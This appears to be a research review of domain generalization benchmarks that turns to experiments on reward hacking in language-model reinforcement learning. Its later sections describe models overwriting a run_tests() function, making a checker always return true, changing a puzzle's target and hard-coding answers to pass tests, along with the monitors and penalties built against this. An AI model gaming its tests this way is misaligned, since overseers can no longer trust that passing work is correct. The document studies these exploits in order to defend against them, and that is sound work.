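| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

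Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The datasets are equally large, so size can't explain the drop. In repeated comparisons between LAION-Natural and random samples, at several sizes down to 4 million images, the model trained on photographs consistently had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on a random sample on most rendition test sets.

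This is the strongest evidence in the section, because the researchers changed the pretraining data instead of inferring its influence from scores. The main gap is that they didn't control which objects appear in each subset. If LAION's drawings show more of the tested objects than its photographs do, some of the gain from adding drawings comes from the objects and not the style. They also studied only one pair of domains and used models much smaller than the largest CLIP networks.

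CLIP does generalize somewhat from photographs to drawings. A score of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with 200 to 1,000 classes, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But a method that starts from ordinary CLIP and is tested on PACS sketches uses a model already trained on millions of drawings. By contrast, the same classifiers label only about 1% of ImageNet as renditions. The leak in the original DomainBed experiments therefore mainly affected photographic test domains, and the move to CLIP extended it to drawings, paintings and clip art.

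### Should a benchmark remove pretraining?

Hardly anyone deploys an image classifier trained from scratch, so a benchmark without pretraining may measure the wrong thing. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with weight averaging, and it scored 28.0% on average across the five datasets, compared with 73.6% for the pretrained CLIP network using the same method. With a gap this large, the best method for networks trained from scratch may not be the best for pretrained ones. This also weakens Yu's case for judging other rankings against from-scratch rankings.

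Yu's team accepts much of this. They call training from scratch too limited for real applications and say that anyone who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest weights available. They recommend self-supervised weights for the narrower purpose of comparing how well methods carry over what they learn from training domains to test domains. Teterwak and colleagues describe CLIP pretraining as the more realistic setting, so they keep it and change the scoring.

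Keeping pretraining seems right, but it makes the choice of test domain more important. A company that sorts clip art from the web benefits if its model has already seen millions of similar pictures, so a score on DomainNet's clip art is a fair forecast for it. A hospital with an unusual staining process doesn't get this benefit, so the same score would overstate the model's reliability there. The benchmark's test domain should be about as unfamiliar to the pretrained model as the data it will be used on.

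PACS has little left to measure for models built on CLIP. CLIP without further training gets 97.0%, CLIPood 96.8% and the reference model 97.2%. On the wildlife camera pictures, the same three models get 33.2%, 58.5% and 92.4%. That leaves plenty of room for a better method, although the reference model has the advantage of training on pictures from the test location. Reporting the pretrained model's score before any further training, alongside ERM, would expose cases like PACS with almost no extra work. The same control would help with language models whose training data may have described an exploit before researchers held it out.

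## ERM++ and later attempts to beat plain training

No method tested in DomainBed beat the benchmark's version of ERM by a clear margin, but within two years several new methods scored two to four points higher on the same image datasets. A better-trained version of ERM then caught up with most of them, so whether they beat plain training depends partly on what counts as plain training. Domain generalization methods were supposed to learn something from the differences between domains, but a method can beat ERM without doing that, simply by training the network better.

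### Averaging weights and staying close to the pretrained network

A network's weights change a little at every training step. Instead of keeping the last set of weights $\theta_T$, a researcher can keep the average of all the sets from step $t_0$ onwards,

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{T-t_0+1}\sum_{t=t_0}^{T}\theta_t,$$

and make predictions with the averaged network. The explanation in *SWAD* (2021) is that averaging leads to flat minima, regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. Networks in such regions should cope better with new data, whether it comes from familiar domains or unseen ones. SWAD uses validation data from the training domains to decide which stretch of training to average over.

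MIRO, the method in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022), keeps a copy of the pretrained network and penalizes the network being trained when its features lose information about the copy's features. The penalty has a weight $\lambda$, like CORAL's.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, collected results for these methods on DomainBed's five non-digit datasets. All of them use ResNet-50.

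| Method | What it adds to ERM | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | nothing | 64.2 |
| CORAL | matches features between domains | 64.5 |
| MIRO | keeps features close to the pretrained ones | 65.9 |
| SWAD | averages weights within one run | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | both | 67.3 |
| DiWA | averages the weights of 20 to 60 networks | 68.0 |
| MIRO with SWAD | both | 68.1 |

The numbers come from several papers, so small gaps mean little. For example, ERM scores 67.6% on Office-Home here and 66.5% in DomainBed. But SWAD and the combined methods lead by much more than that, and their leads hold on all or nearly all of the five datasets. SWAD also kept its lead in Yu's experiments without pretraining, so it does more than preserve ImageNet features.

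MIRO's lead over ERM depends much more on the starting network. It was 1.3 points with self-supervised MoCo-v3 weights and 12.6 points with a CLIP vision transformer, where ERM scored 61.1% and MIRO 73.7%. Based on the scores in *ERM++*, CLIP averages about 68% on these five datasets without further training. More than half of MIRO's 12.6 points therefore come from avoiding the damage that plain fine-tuning does to CLIP.

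*Ensemble of Averages* combines the predictions of several weight-averaged networks from independent runs. It reaches 68.0% with ResNet-50, about four points above ERM, but it has to run every network for each prediction. In the paper's experiments, weight averaging also made accuracy on the training domains a better guide to accuracy on the hidden domain, so training-domain validation picked better checkpoints.

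### Do the winners use domain labels?

CORAL needs a domain label for each training image, such as "photograph" or "sketch". Weight averaging and MIRO, whose penalty compares two networks on the same image, can train on mixed images without those labels.

Domain labels do enter in one minor way, through the batches. Teterwak and colleagues build each batch from equal parts of every training domain, with DomainBed's default of 32 images per domain. Their ERM therefore minimizes

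$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}R_d(f)$$

instead of the pooled average, in which a domain with more images has more weight. This is a mild use of the labels, and the rivals' gains can't come from it if their ERM baseline does the same.

As a rough estimate from the table, comparing domains adds little once weight averaging is in place. Adding CORAL to SWAD raises the average from 66.9% to 67.3%, and changes on individual datasets range from −0.2 points on VLCS to +1.0 on the wildlife cameras. CORAL improved plain ERM by a similarly small amount.

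Teterwak and colleagues also tested a form of averaging that used the domain labels. They trained one network on all the training domains, continued training a separate specialist on each domain, and averaged the specialists. This scored 46.1% on DomainNet, compared with 44.1% for ERM and 48.0% for averaging a single run that ignored the domains. They suspect that each domain had too little data to produce a good specialist.

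### ERM++ component by component

ERM++ has the same objective as ERM. Teterwak and colleagues used DomainBed's default learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay without tuning them, and changed four things that DomainBed had left fixed.

DomainBed trains for a fixed number of steps, and validation accuracy on many of the datasets is still rising when training ends. ERM++ checks validation accuracy every 300 steps and cuts the learning rate tenfold at each of the first two plateaus. It stops at the third plateau or at four times DomainBed's step limit, whichever comes first.

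DomainBed sets aside a fifth of each training domain for validation and never trains on it. ERM++ uses that fifth to find the training length and the learning-rate schedule, then retrains on all the data with the same schedule.

ERM++ initializes ResNet-50 with AugMix weights instead of the usual ImageNet weights, which come from an old training recipe. The AugMix weights come from a network trained to give consistent predictions for an image and two distorted copies of it.

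ERM++ regularizes training in three ways. It averages the weights over nearly the whole run. It trains the new final classifier alone for 500 steps before updating the rest of the network, because a randomly initialized classifier produces large, noisy gradients that can damage the pretrained features. It also unfreezes batch normalization, a rescaling of the features that earlier work usually kept at its pretrained values. Recomputing the rescaling on each batch adds some noise, which limits overfitting.

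Teterwak and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time (middle column of this table) and by removing each one from the complete recipe (last column). The complete recipe scores 68.9%.

| Component | Accuracy after adding it | Complete recipe without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM with unfrozen batch normalization | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Weight averaging | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| Retraining on all the data | 66.5 | 67.7 |
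| Training the classifier first | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| Automatic training length | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| AugMix starting weights | 68.9 | 67.6 |

Weight averaging matters most, whether components are added one at a time or removed from the complete recipe. How much each of the others contributes depends on which components are already in use. On DomainNet, retraining on all the data added 0.4 points when it came right after weight averaging, but removing it from the complete recipe lowered accuracy by 5 points.

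Teterwak and colleagues (WACV 2025) report that ERM++ gains more than 5 points over earlier ERM baselines with ResNet-50. The gain is 5.2 points over the first row of this table and 4.7 points over the 64.2% in the earlier table. Either way, tuning the baseline raised the score more than any method in the earlier table did, including DiWA, which trains dozens of networks.

ERM++ leads the best specialized method, MIRO with SWAD, by a smaller margin of 0.8 points. It would be slightly behind with the standard starting weights (67.6%) or without the retraining (67.7%), and the competing methods' published scores had neither the better weights nor the retraining. Teterwak and colleagues defend the retraining by arguing that data used for tuning is training data anyway. That seems right, but then the competing methods should be retrained too. When they added MIRO to ERM++, the average rose to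 69.4%. MIRO's advantage over the baseline shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5, and it was ahead on only two of the five datasets.

Another problem is that ERM++ chose its starting weights by a mild form of oracle selection. It compared four sets of ResNet-50 weights by average accuracy on the hidden domains and took the best. AugMix scored 68.4% and the standard weights 66.6%. The comparison is also evidence against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's guess that accuracy on unseen domains would mainly follow accuracy on ImageNet. The heavily tuned ResNet A1 weights score 4.3 points higher than the standard weights on ImageNet but 4.3 points lower on the hidden domains.

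With the larger ViT-B vision transformers, ERM++ reaches 78.6% and ERM 61.1%, which is the source of the claimed lead of more than 15 points. However, ERM started from CLIP, while ERM++ started from DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on 142 million curated images. ERM++ also updated only the attention layers, which added 1.6 points. Starting from CLIP, ERM++ scores 76.9%, still 15.8 points ahead of ERM and 3.2 ahead of MIRO. As with MIRO, much of the lead over ERM comes from avoiding the damage that plain training does to CLIP.

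ERM++ takes little compute to tune because it needs two training passes, while MIRO needs a search over four values of $\lambda$ and DiWA needs about 60 runs. With DomainBed's shorter step limit, ERM++ uses half as much compute as MIRO and scores 68.4%. The full version can use up to four times as much compute as the short one, which is more than MIRO uses.

### Giving the baseline the same augmentation

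Augmentation raises the same fairness issue. Style transfer repaints one image in the style of another, for example by giving a photograph of a dog the texture of a painting. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) describes a way to do this during training that takes little computation. Each image in a batch keeps its content but, with a fixed probability, takes its style from another image chosen at random from the batch. The two images may come from the same domain or different ones.

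The experiments added this augmentation to both plain training and the leading domain generalization methods of the time. The specialized methods' original advantage almost always disappeared against the augmented baseline. Style transfer targets exactly what changes between photographs, paintings and cartoons, so it may already provide most of the benefit those methods were designed for.

### Eight rivals on video, sound and text

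DomainBed contains only images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a comparable benchmark for networks that combine several kinds of input, and trained 7,402 such networks. The benchmark covers six datasets and three tasks: recognizing actions from video, audio and optical flow (a record of how the pixels move), diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, and judging sentiment from video, audio and text. Depending on the dataset, the domains are different kitchens; humans, animals and cartoon characters; a motor's operating conditions; or whole sentiment datasets.

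For every method and dataset, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random combinations, chose the best by training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more seeds. The table shows results for ERM and MOOSA, the best rival overall. For the two action datasets, the inputs are video and audio. The reference model is trained on the test domain itself.

| Test | ERM | MOOSA | Reference |
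| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in three kitchens | 59.78 | 63.76 | 71.05 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.93 | 70.95 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 78.23 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 | 75.22 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their sentiment results fit that conclusion, but the methods do better in the rest of their tables. There are ten average scores to compare, counting four combinations of inputs for each action dataset. MOOSA beats ERM on all ten, by 3.5 points on average, and CMRF and JAT also beat ERM on all ten. The tables have no error bars, and the ten comparisons overlap in their data, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be pure luck.

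MOOSA also trains the model to reconstruct one kind of input from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds, and it balances how much each kind counts. None of this compares domains, so the gain again seems to come from better training in general. None of the nine methods is ERM with weight averaging. On images, better training alone raised ERM by about five points, so a lead of 3.5 points over a conventionally tuned ERM might disappear against a stronger baseline.

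Dong and colleagues' finding that no method is best everywhere is better supported. MBCD had the best average on the kitchen videos when using both video and audio, but the worst of all nine methods on the motors, below ERM. Rankings also changed when Dong and colleagues corrupted the inputs with blur or wind noise, and SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh.

### Benchmarks that may favour ERM

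All these comparisons assume that the datasets could reveal a better method if there were one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of them couldn't. Their starting point is a pattern called accuracy on the line. If one plots many models by their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line,

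$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{out-of-distribution accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy})+b,\qquad a>0,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On such a dataset, whatever improves accuracy on the training domains also improves it on the hidden one. ERM aims at exactly that, and a method that gives up some in-distribution accuracy to avoid a shortcut gets punished for it. A better method would have to rise above the line.

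A shortcut that hurts on new data should produce the opposite pattern. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but many X-rays with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for tubes does well on similar X-rays but misses patients who haven't been treated yet.

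Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on harmful shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified because they lack the shortcuts that domain generalization methods are supposed to remove.

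The WILDS results fit this account fairly well. According to Stanford HAI, the team found spurious correlations in CivilComments. That is the one WILDS dataset where Group DRO clearly beat ERM, though reweighting by class alone may explain most of the gain. The objection implies that a tie with ERM on PACS is weak evidence against CORAL or IRM, but it provides no evidence for them.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, dispute the inference that harmful shortcuts must be rare in practice because so many realistic datasets show the line. They searched standard test sets and found subsets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. These subsets occasionally made up more than half of the test set. A search for failures will turn up some by chance, so the result depends on the subsets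 being meaningful, and they report that the images in them have something in common. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The flipped labels in Colored MNIST have a similar effect.

Model selection would be harder on benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't rise with in-distribution accuracy. Training-domain validation picks the wrong model on Colored MNIST, and it will tend to do so on any dataset that reliably exposes shortcuts. A benchmark that could show a method beating ERM for the right reason would therefore also need a selection rule that doesn't rely on in-distribution accuracy, such as the matched validation pairs that Li and colleagues built for Colored MNIST.

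## Reward-hacking countermeasures compared on a single known exploit

DomainBed made methods comparable by giving each one the same network, datasets and hyperparameter search. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post by Aria Wong, advised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, is a smaller counterpart for reward hacking. It tests several countermeasures on one language model with one flaw in its coding tests. Their ICLR 2026 workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds the medical environment that rewards flattery.

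### A test function the model can replace

The model is Qwen3-4B, and the tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The dataset excludes problems whose reference solution was wrong, along with training problems that the model already solved in all 16 attempts. That left 992 problems for training and 113 for testing. Before training, the model solved about 12% of the test problems.

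The scoring program calls a function named run_tests(), which holds the real tests. If the model's answer defines a function with the same name, it replaces the real one. The prompt mentions the name but not that the function can be replaced. Passing the tests earns 3 points and correct formatting earns 0.5, so a wrong program with its own sham tests gets the same 3.5 points as a right one. The team counts an answer as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests and fails the real ones.

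The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each problem and compares them with one another. It makes answer $i$ more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose 15 answers are wrong and one is a hack. The hack's advantage is then almost 4, and each wrong answer's is about −0.25. On problems that the model can rarely solve, a single lucky hack is the strongest signal it gets.

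The untrained model hacked, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With the loophole open, hacking appeared in every run after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. The trained models hacked in about 79% of their answers to the test problems. In another 14%, the program was correct but the model had replaced the test function anyway. The baseline without the loophole hacked in about 0% of its answers.

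By those figures, between 14% and 21% of the unprotected model's answers were correct, so training with the loophole hadn't destroyed its ability to code. For the official coding score, the team closed the loophole and had each model answer the 113 test problems ten times.

### Penalties and screening

Both of these countermeasures need a monitor, which labels answers as hacks or not. A penalty subtracts points from a flagged answer, in this case 3, the value of passing the tests. Screening removes flagged answers from the update altogether. (Gradient routing, which a later section covers, keeps them but confines what the model learns from them.)

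A penalty and screening have different effects when another answer in the group is correct. In a group with one correct answer, one hack and 14 wrong answers, a penalty reduces the hack's reward to 0.5, which is below the group's average, so training makes the hack less likely. Screening neither encourages nor discourages the hack.

The team tried both with several monitors. One labeled every answer correctly using the real tests, and the team made weaker versions by randomly flipping labels until 90% or 70% were right. Another was a probe, a small classifier that read the activations, or internal signals, that the answer produced in the untrained model. A third was a judge, another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5). The team ran each combination with three random seeds.

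| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real tests | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | 1 of 3 runs learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | no run above 20% hacking | 2 of 3 runs learned to hack |

The 0.9% is odd for a monitor that makes no mistakes. The post's explanation is that screening doesn't remove related behaviour. A correct program that also replaces the test function isn't a hack under the team's definition, so it stayed in the update and received full reward. As the model replaced the function more often, it also produced some hacks.

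With the real tests as monitor, both countermeasures had higher coding scores than the loophole-free baseline, and the differences were statistically significant. The team was surprised and wondered whether something like attempted hacking also happens when no loophole exists, or whether hacking is associated with poor reasoning. The penalty is unlikely to explain the result, because a penalty of 3 with perfect labels gives 3.5 points to a correct answer and 0.5 to any other properly formatted answer, almost exactly as in the loophole-free environment. The main remaining difference is that the baseline's prompt doesn't name a test function. The workshop version claims only that the best countermeasures reach coding scores comparable to those of models trained without a loophole.

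A developer who had the real tests could use them directly as the reward. Like oracle selection, this monitor shows what is achievable with information that is unavailable in real applications.

Imperfect monitors reduced coding ability. The correlation between the monitor's accuracy and the final coding score was 0.75 over the 15 penalty runs and 0.83 over the 15 screening runs. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left the coding score 2.3 points higher than a penalty did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A correct program that the monitor flags by mistake loses its 3 points under a penalty, while screening only ignores it. The judge flagged 85–95% of hacks during training, but only about half of its labels were right, so it must have flagged many honest answers too. When used as a penalty, it kept hacking low but considerably reduced coding ability.

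The size of the penalty matters as well. If the monitor catches a share $c$ of hacks and the penalty is $p$, a hack earns on average

$$3.5-c\,p,$$

and a wrong answer earns 0.5. A hack therefore pays better than a wrong answer unless $c\,p\ge 3$. With $p=3$ and $c=0.9$, the hack earns 0.8, and one of the three runs with 90% correct labels did end in heavy hacking. The team calculates that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the hack's average to −0.1, though it would also punish wrongly flagged answers more. They kept the penalty at 3 in the benchmark, so a tuned penalty might do better.

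### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model goes into use. This doesn't require a monitor. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues proposed the method in separate papers in October 2025. An announcement of both papers, *Inoculation prompting*, describes a model fine-tuned on programs that all cheat by hard-coding the values the tests expect. With ordinary prompts, the model learns to hard-code whenever it sees a coding problem. If the training prompts request hard-coding, the model can learn to do it as a way of following the request, and its default behaviour should change less.

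Those papers mostly worked with fixed sets of example answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so the added instruction also affects what it tries. The team looked for instructions that made the untrained model hack more often. One told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. Another said the problem was meant to check the coding environment for flaws and invited the model to exploit any it noticed. A third described the loophole itself, and the team also combined this description with the other instructions. This method should lead every model to hack during training, and all but one did.

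The protection was modest and varied by model. Some models rarely hacked once the instruction was gone, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Combining the first instruction with the description of the loophole protected best but also reduced coding ability the most. Only someone who already knows the exploit can write such a description, and the team notes that including it gives up much of the method's ability to generalize. *Inoculation prompting* may still work better elsewhere, since in *Countdown-Code* a request for the hack produced hack rates near 100% in training and almost none after the request was removed. Anthropic researchers had instead used the method to stop hacking from spreading into broader misbehaviour, an effect the team didn't measure.

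### Three runs are too few

Most runs with a monitor ended either with almost no hacking or with a hack rate of 40–60%, so an average over three runs may not match any of them. When the monitor's labels were 90% correct, the penalty runs had an average hack rate of 15%, which came from a single run that hacked in nearly half of its answers. When the labels were 70% correct, no penalty run went above 20%. Someone who had trained only one model per monitor could have concluded that the less accurate monitor was safer.

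Across all five monitors, one of 15 penalty runs and four of 15 screening runs had hacking rates above 20%. That fits the argument that penalties discourage hacks more actively than screening does, but two equally safe methods would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in three. The team warns that looking at one run would often have led to wrong conclusions.

Three runs aren't many either. If a countermeasure fails in 20% of training runs, three runs will all succeed about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$), and ten runs will all succeed about a tenth of the time ($0.8^{10}\approx0.11$). The team's significance tests average the 30 answers to each problem, ten from each of three models, and compare the averages in pairs. This accounts for some problems being harder than others but gives little evidence about how a fourth training run would turn out.

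Cost is the obvious reason for stopping at three. A run without a probe or judge took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. In the funding request *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, Wong puts the computing cost of the whole project at $7,909. An outside user writes there that the code replicates.

### New problems, old exploit

The 113 test problems were new to the trained models. The team also renamed the test function at evaluation, drawing from ten similar names, so a model couldn't succeed just by memorizing run_tests(). The exploit was the same in training and testing.

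The exploit was also familiar to the monitors. The probe learned from hacked answers that earlier models had written in this environment, mostly to problems of the same kind, and the judge's instructions list overwriting the evaluation function as their first example of a hack. The team chose the wording of those instructions by trying several versions on the probe's data. The test was therefore like testing the tumour classifier on new patches from the training hospitals and none from the fifth.

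The environment would have allowed a harder test. The team built two more loopholes, in which the prompt shows the model a test function with ten of the tests and asks it to return the code. They trained one model on each without a countermeasure, and both learned to hack within 200 steps. The probe's training data included all three loopholes, so none was held out. All three also involve tampering with the test function, so they probably belong to one exploit family anyway.

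Two studies from 2026 tested more elaborate countermeasures, and both have the same limit.

| Study | Exploit in training and at test | New at test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | rewriting the test function | LeetCode problems |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | answer disguised as a problem number | 1,498 problems |
| Wang and colleagues, code | answer leaked in the prompt | 2,297 problems |
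| Wang and colleagues, logic | guessing among a few fixed choices | 730 questions |

*From Rebound to Remedy* comes closer to a countermeasure that doesn't depend on known exploits. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, none about coding, that differed only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences over 60 of the pairs, which gave them a "shortcut" direction. During training they measured how far each answer's activations pointed that way, standardized the score within the group to get $z_i$, and used the reward

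$$r'_i=r_i-\alpha\max(z_i,0).$$

The researchers built the shortcut direction without examples of hacks, but they chose it over similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated because it tracked test rewriting most closely. They also set $\alpha=2$ after trying several values on one of the two models they report on. These results don't show whether the same direction and weight would suppress a different exploit. The researchers used two other problem collections, HumanEval and MBPP, which they call out-of-distribution, but only to measure coding ability with the loophole closed.

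*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers two quite different exploits. In mathematics and code, the prompt contains the answer in disguised form. Wang, Pham and colleagues label hacks by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model's answer stops being correct. The logic task is multiple choice, so a model can collect rewards by guessing, for instance by always choosing the most common option.

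Their detector computes how the model's weights would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely, and compresses that change into a short list of numbers. It sorts these lists into two clusters, and a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. On the logic and code tasks, the detector's F1 score was around 80%, against about 60% for the next-best method. Training only on answers that the detector classified as honest reduced hacking and narrowed the gap to models trained without the exploit. But the detector is useful only after someone finds examples of the exploit in the clusters. The reported experiments evaluate each task separately, although with two exploit families available, the detector could have been set up on leaked answers and tested on guessing.

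A held-out exploit, like a distribution shift in WILDS, is a useful test only if it affects an untreated model. EleutherAI found that after fine-tuning on some exploits, Qwen models hacked clearly more on the others only when explicitly asked to hack, while hacking spread more readily to the other exploits in GPT-OSS models. A countermeasure tested on Qwen3-4B with a new exploit might therefore look successful only because the untreated model would rarely have used that exploit anyway.

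*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is a larger follow-up that corrects several of these weaknesses. It uses ten seeds per experiment and three environments, which reward test overwriting, flattery in medical conversations and invented facts in biographies. The baselines include the untrained model, the loophole-free run, the unmonitored run, perfect labels, and labels that are 90%, 70% or 50% correct. The main probe learns from data outside the environment, and the judge's instructions describe hacking in general without mentioning the loophole. The judge still uses some information about the exploit, because its cutoff for flagging an answer comes from examples within the environment. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its effect during training, so a high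 score on a fixed collection of known hacks can't replace the training runs.

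## Countermeasures tested on new tasks and new kinds of hacking

The overwritten-tests benchmark tested models on new programming problems but with the same exploit. *Countdown-Code* changes the exploit too, penalizing cheating in a number game and then looking for a different kind of cheating on programming problems. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on one kind of reward hacking and tests it on two others. Researchers at Anthropic have run a related test, giving models safety training in conversations and then checking its effect when the models act on their own.

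### A number game with two editable files

In the game Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number once. *Countdown-Code* turns this into a small programming task. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second holds a function that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can edit either.

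The environment can score every answer in two ways. The training reward depends on whether the answer's checking function accepts its expression. The true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle, which simple arithmetic can verify. An answer that earns the training reward but not the true reward is a hack.

Models cheat in two main ways. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, a 3-billion-parameter model changed the target to 175 because it had found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175. A 7-billion-parameter model kept the target but replaced the checking function with one that always returns "true".

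Only two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its own test file, a common way to clean such data, so they also kept the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hack rate of 96.3% under reinforcement learning, almost always by replacing the checking function. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, so it couldn't be used to test a countermeasure.

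### From a replaced check to memorized answers

The penalty in *Countdown-Code* lowers the reward when the model has tampered with the task, so training needs a way to detect tampering. Monitoring the test file would catch the 7-billion-parameter model but miss the smaller one, which changed the target instead. Checking the expression against the original numbers and target catches both. Because that check is the true reward, the experiment shows what a penalty achieves when detection is nearly perfect, as do the runs monitored with the real tests in the overwritten-tests benchmark.

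The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the game with and without a penalty, then tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and on LeetCode problems. They showed the model up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. With the penalty, the hack rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval and from 0.14 to 0.03 on LeetCode.

The exploit did change between training and test, from overwriting the check to hard-coding the answers. These are different exploit families, so hard-coding counts as a held-out exploit, and hacking still fell by more than half. On the new problems, a hack meant copying values from the visible tests into the program or returning a constant chosen to pass them. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the largest number below $n$ that divides $n$ evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the trained model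 wrote a program that returns 1 for every input.

However, the model was trained only in the game and did not learn from the programming problems, so the penalty never had to discourage hard-coding. The penalty reduced the spillover from one hack to another, presumably because the penalized model had learned less cheating. If a developer trained on the programming problems themselves, hard-coding would earn reward, and a penalty triggered by changes to the test file would not discourage it.

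The spillover may also depend on the wording of the test prompt. EleutherAI found that Qwen models carried hacking over to other exploits mainly when asked to hack. The HumanEval prompt in *Countdown-Code* doesn't ask for hacking, but it tells the model that only passing the check function counts, which may hint at it.

A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, judged which solutions were hacks. It disagreed with human labels on 14% of the trained Qwen model's HumanEval solutions and 10% of its LeetCode solutions. The 23-point drop on HumanEval is well above that level of disagreement, but the 11-point drop on LeetCode is about the same size, so it is less certain. Both drops come from a single model.

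The only simpler countermeasures the researchers tried were a mild and a strict instruction not to cheat, and the results on new tasks compare only penalties of different sizes. The more important comparison would be with the loophole-free baseline, which here means training on the true reward. It uses the same information as the penalty and has no penalty size to tune. If it also brought HumanEval down to 0.15, the gain would come from not learning to cheat, by whatever means, rather than from the penalty itself.

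### Inoculation in the same game

Inoculation prompting, which gave uneven protection in the overwritten-tests benchmark, worked almost completely in *Countdown-Code*. Text added to the training prompts told the model it could override the checking function to always return "true". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then cheated in nearly every training answer, but they almost never cheated once the text was removed.

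This test changed only the prompt. The task was still the number game, the exploit was the one the added text described, and whoever wrote that text had to know the exploit already. The researchers conclude that the models had tied cheating to the prompt and had not deeply internalized it. If so, a later prompt that mentions a loophole could bring the cheating back, and a test with the instruction fully removed wouldn't reveal this.

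### An auditor trained on one kind of hacking

Beigi and colleagues use a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, instead of rewarding answers by running tests. Language models can exploit errors in what the reward model has learned. The paper covers three such exploits: sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), length bias (padding answers), and code gaming (hard-coding outputs or manipulating tests).

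Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), has two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognize its exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues rank them by

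$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how much higher the Hacker's answer scores than the answer people preferred. $C$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions in activation space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. $S$ is therefore high when the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one by moving away from the rejected answer in a direction that doesn't match human preference.

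In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and a fresh model trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

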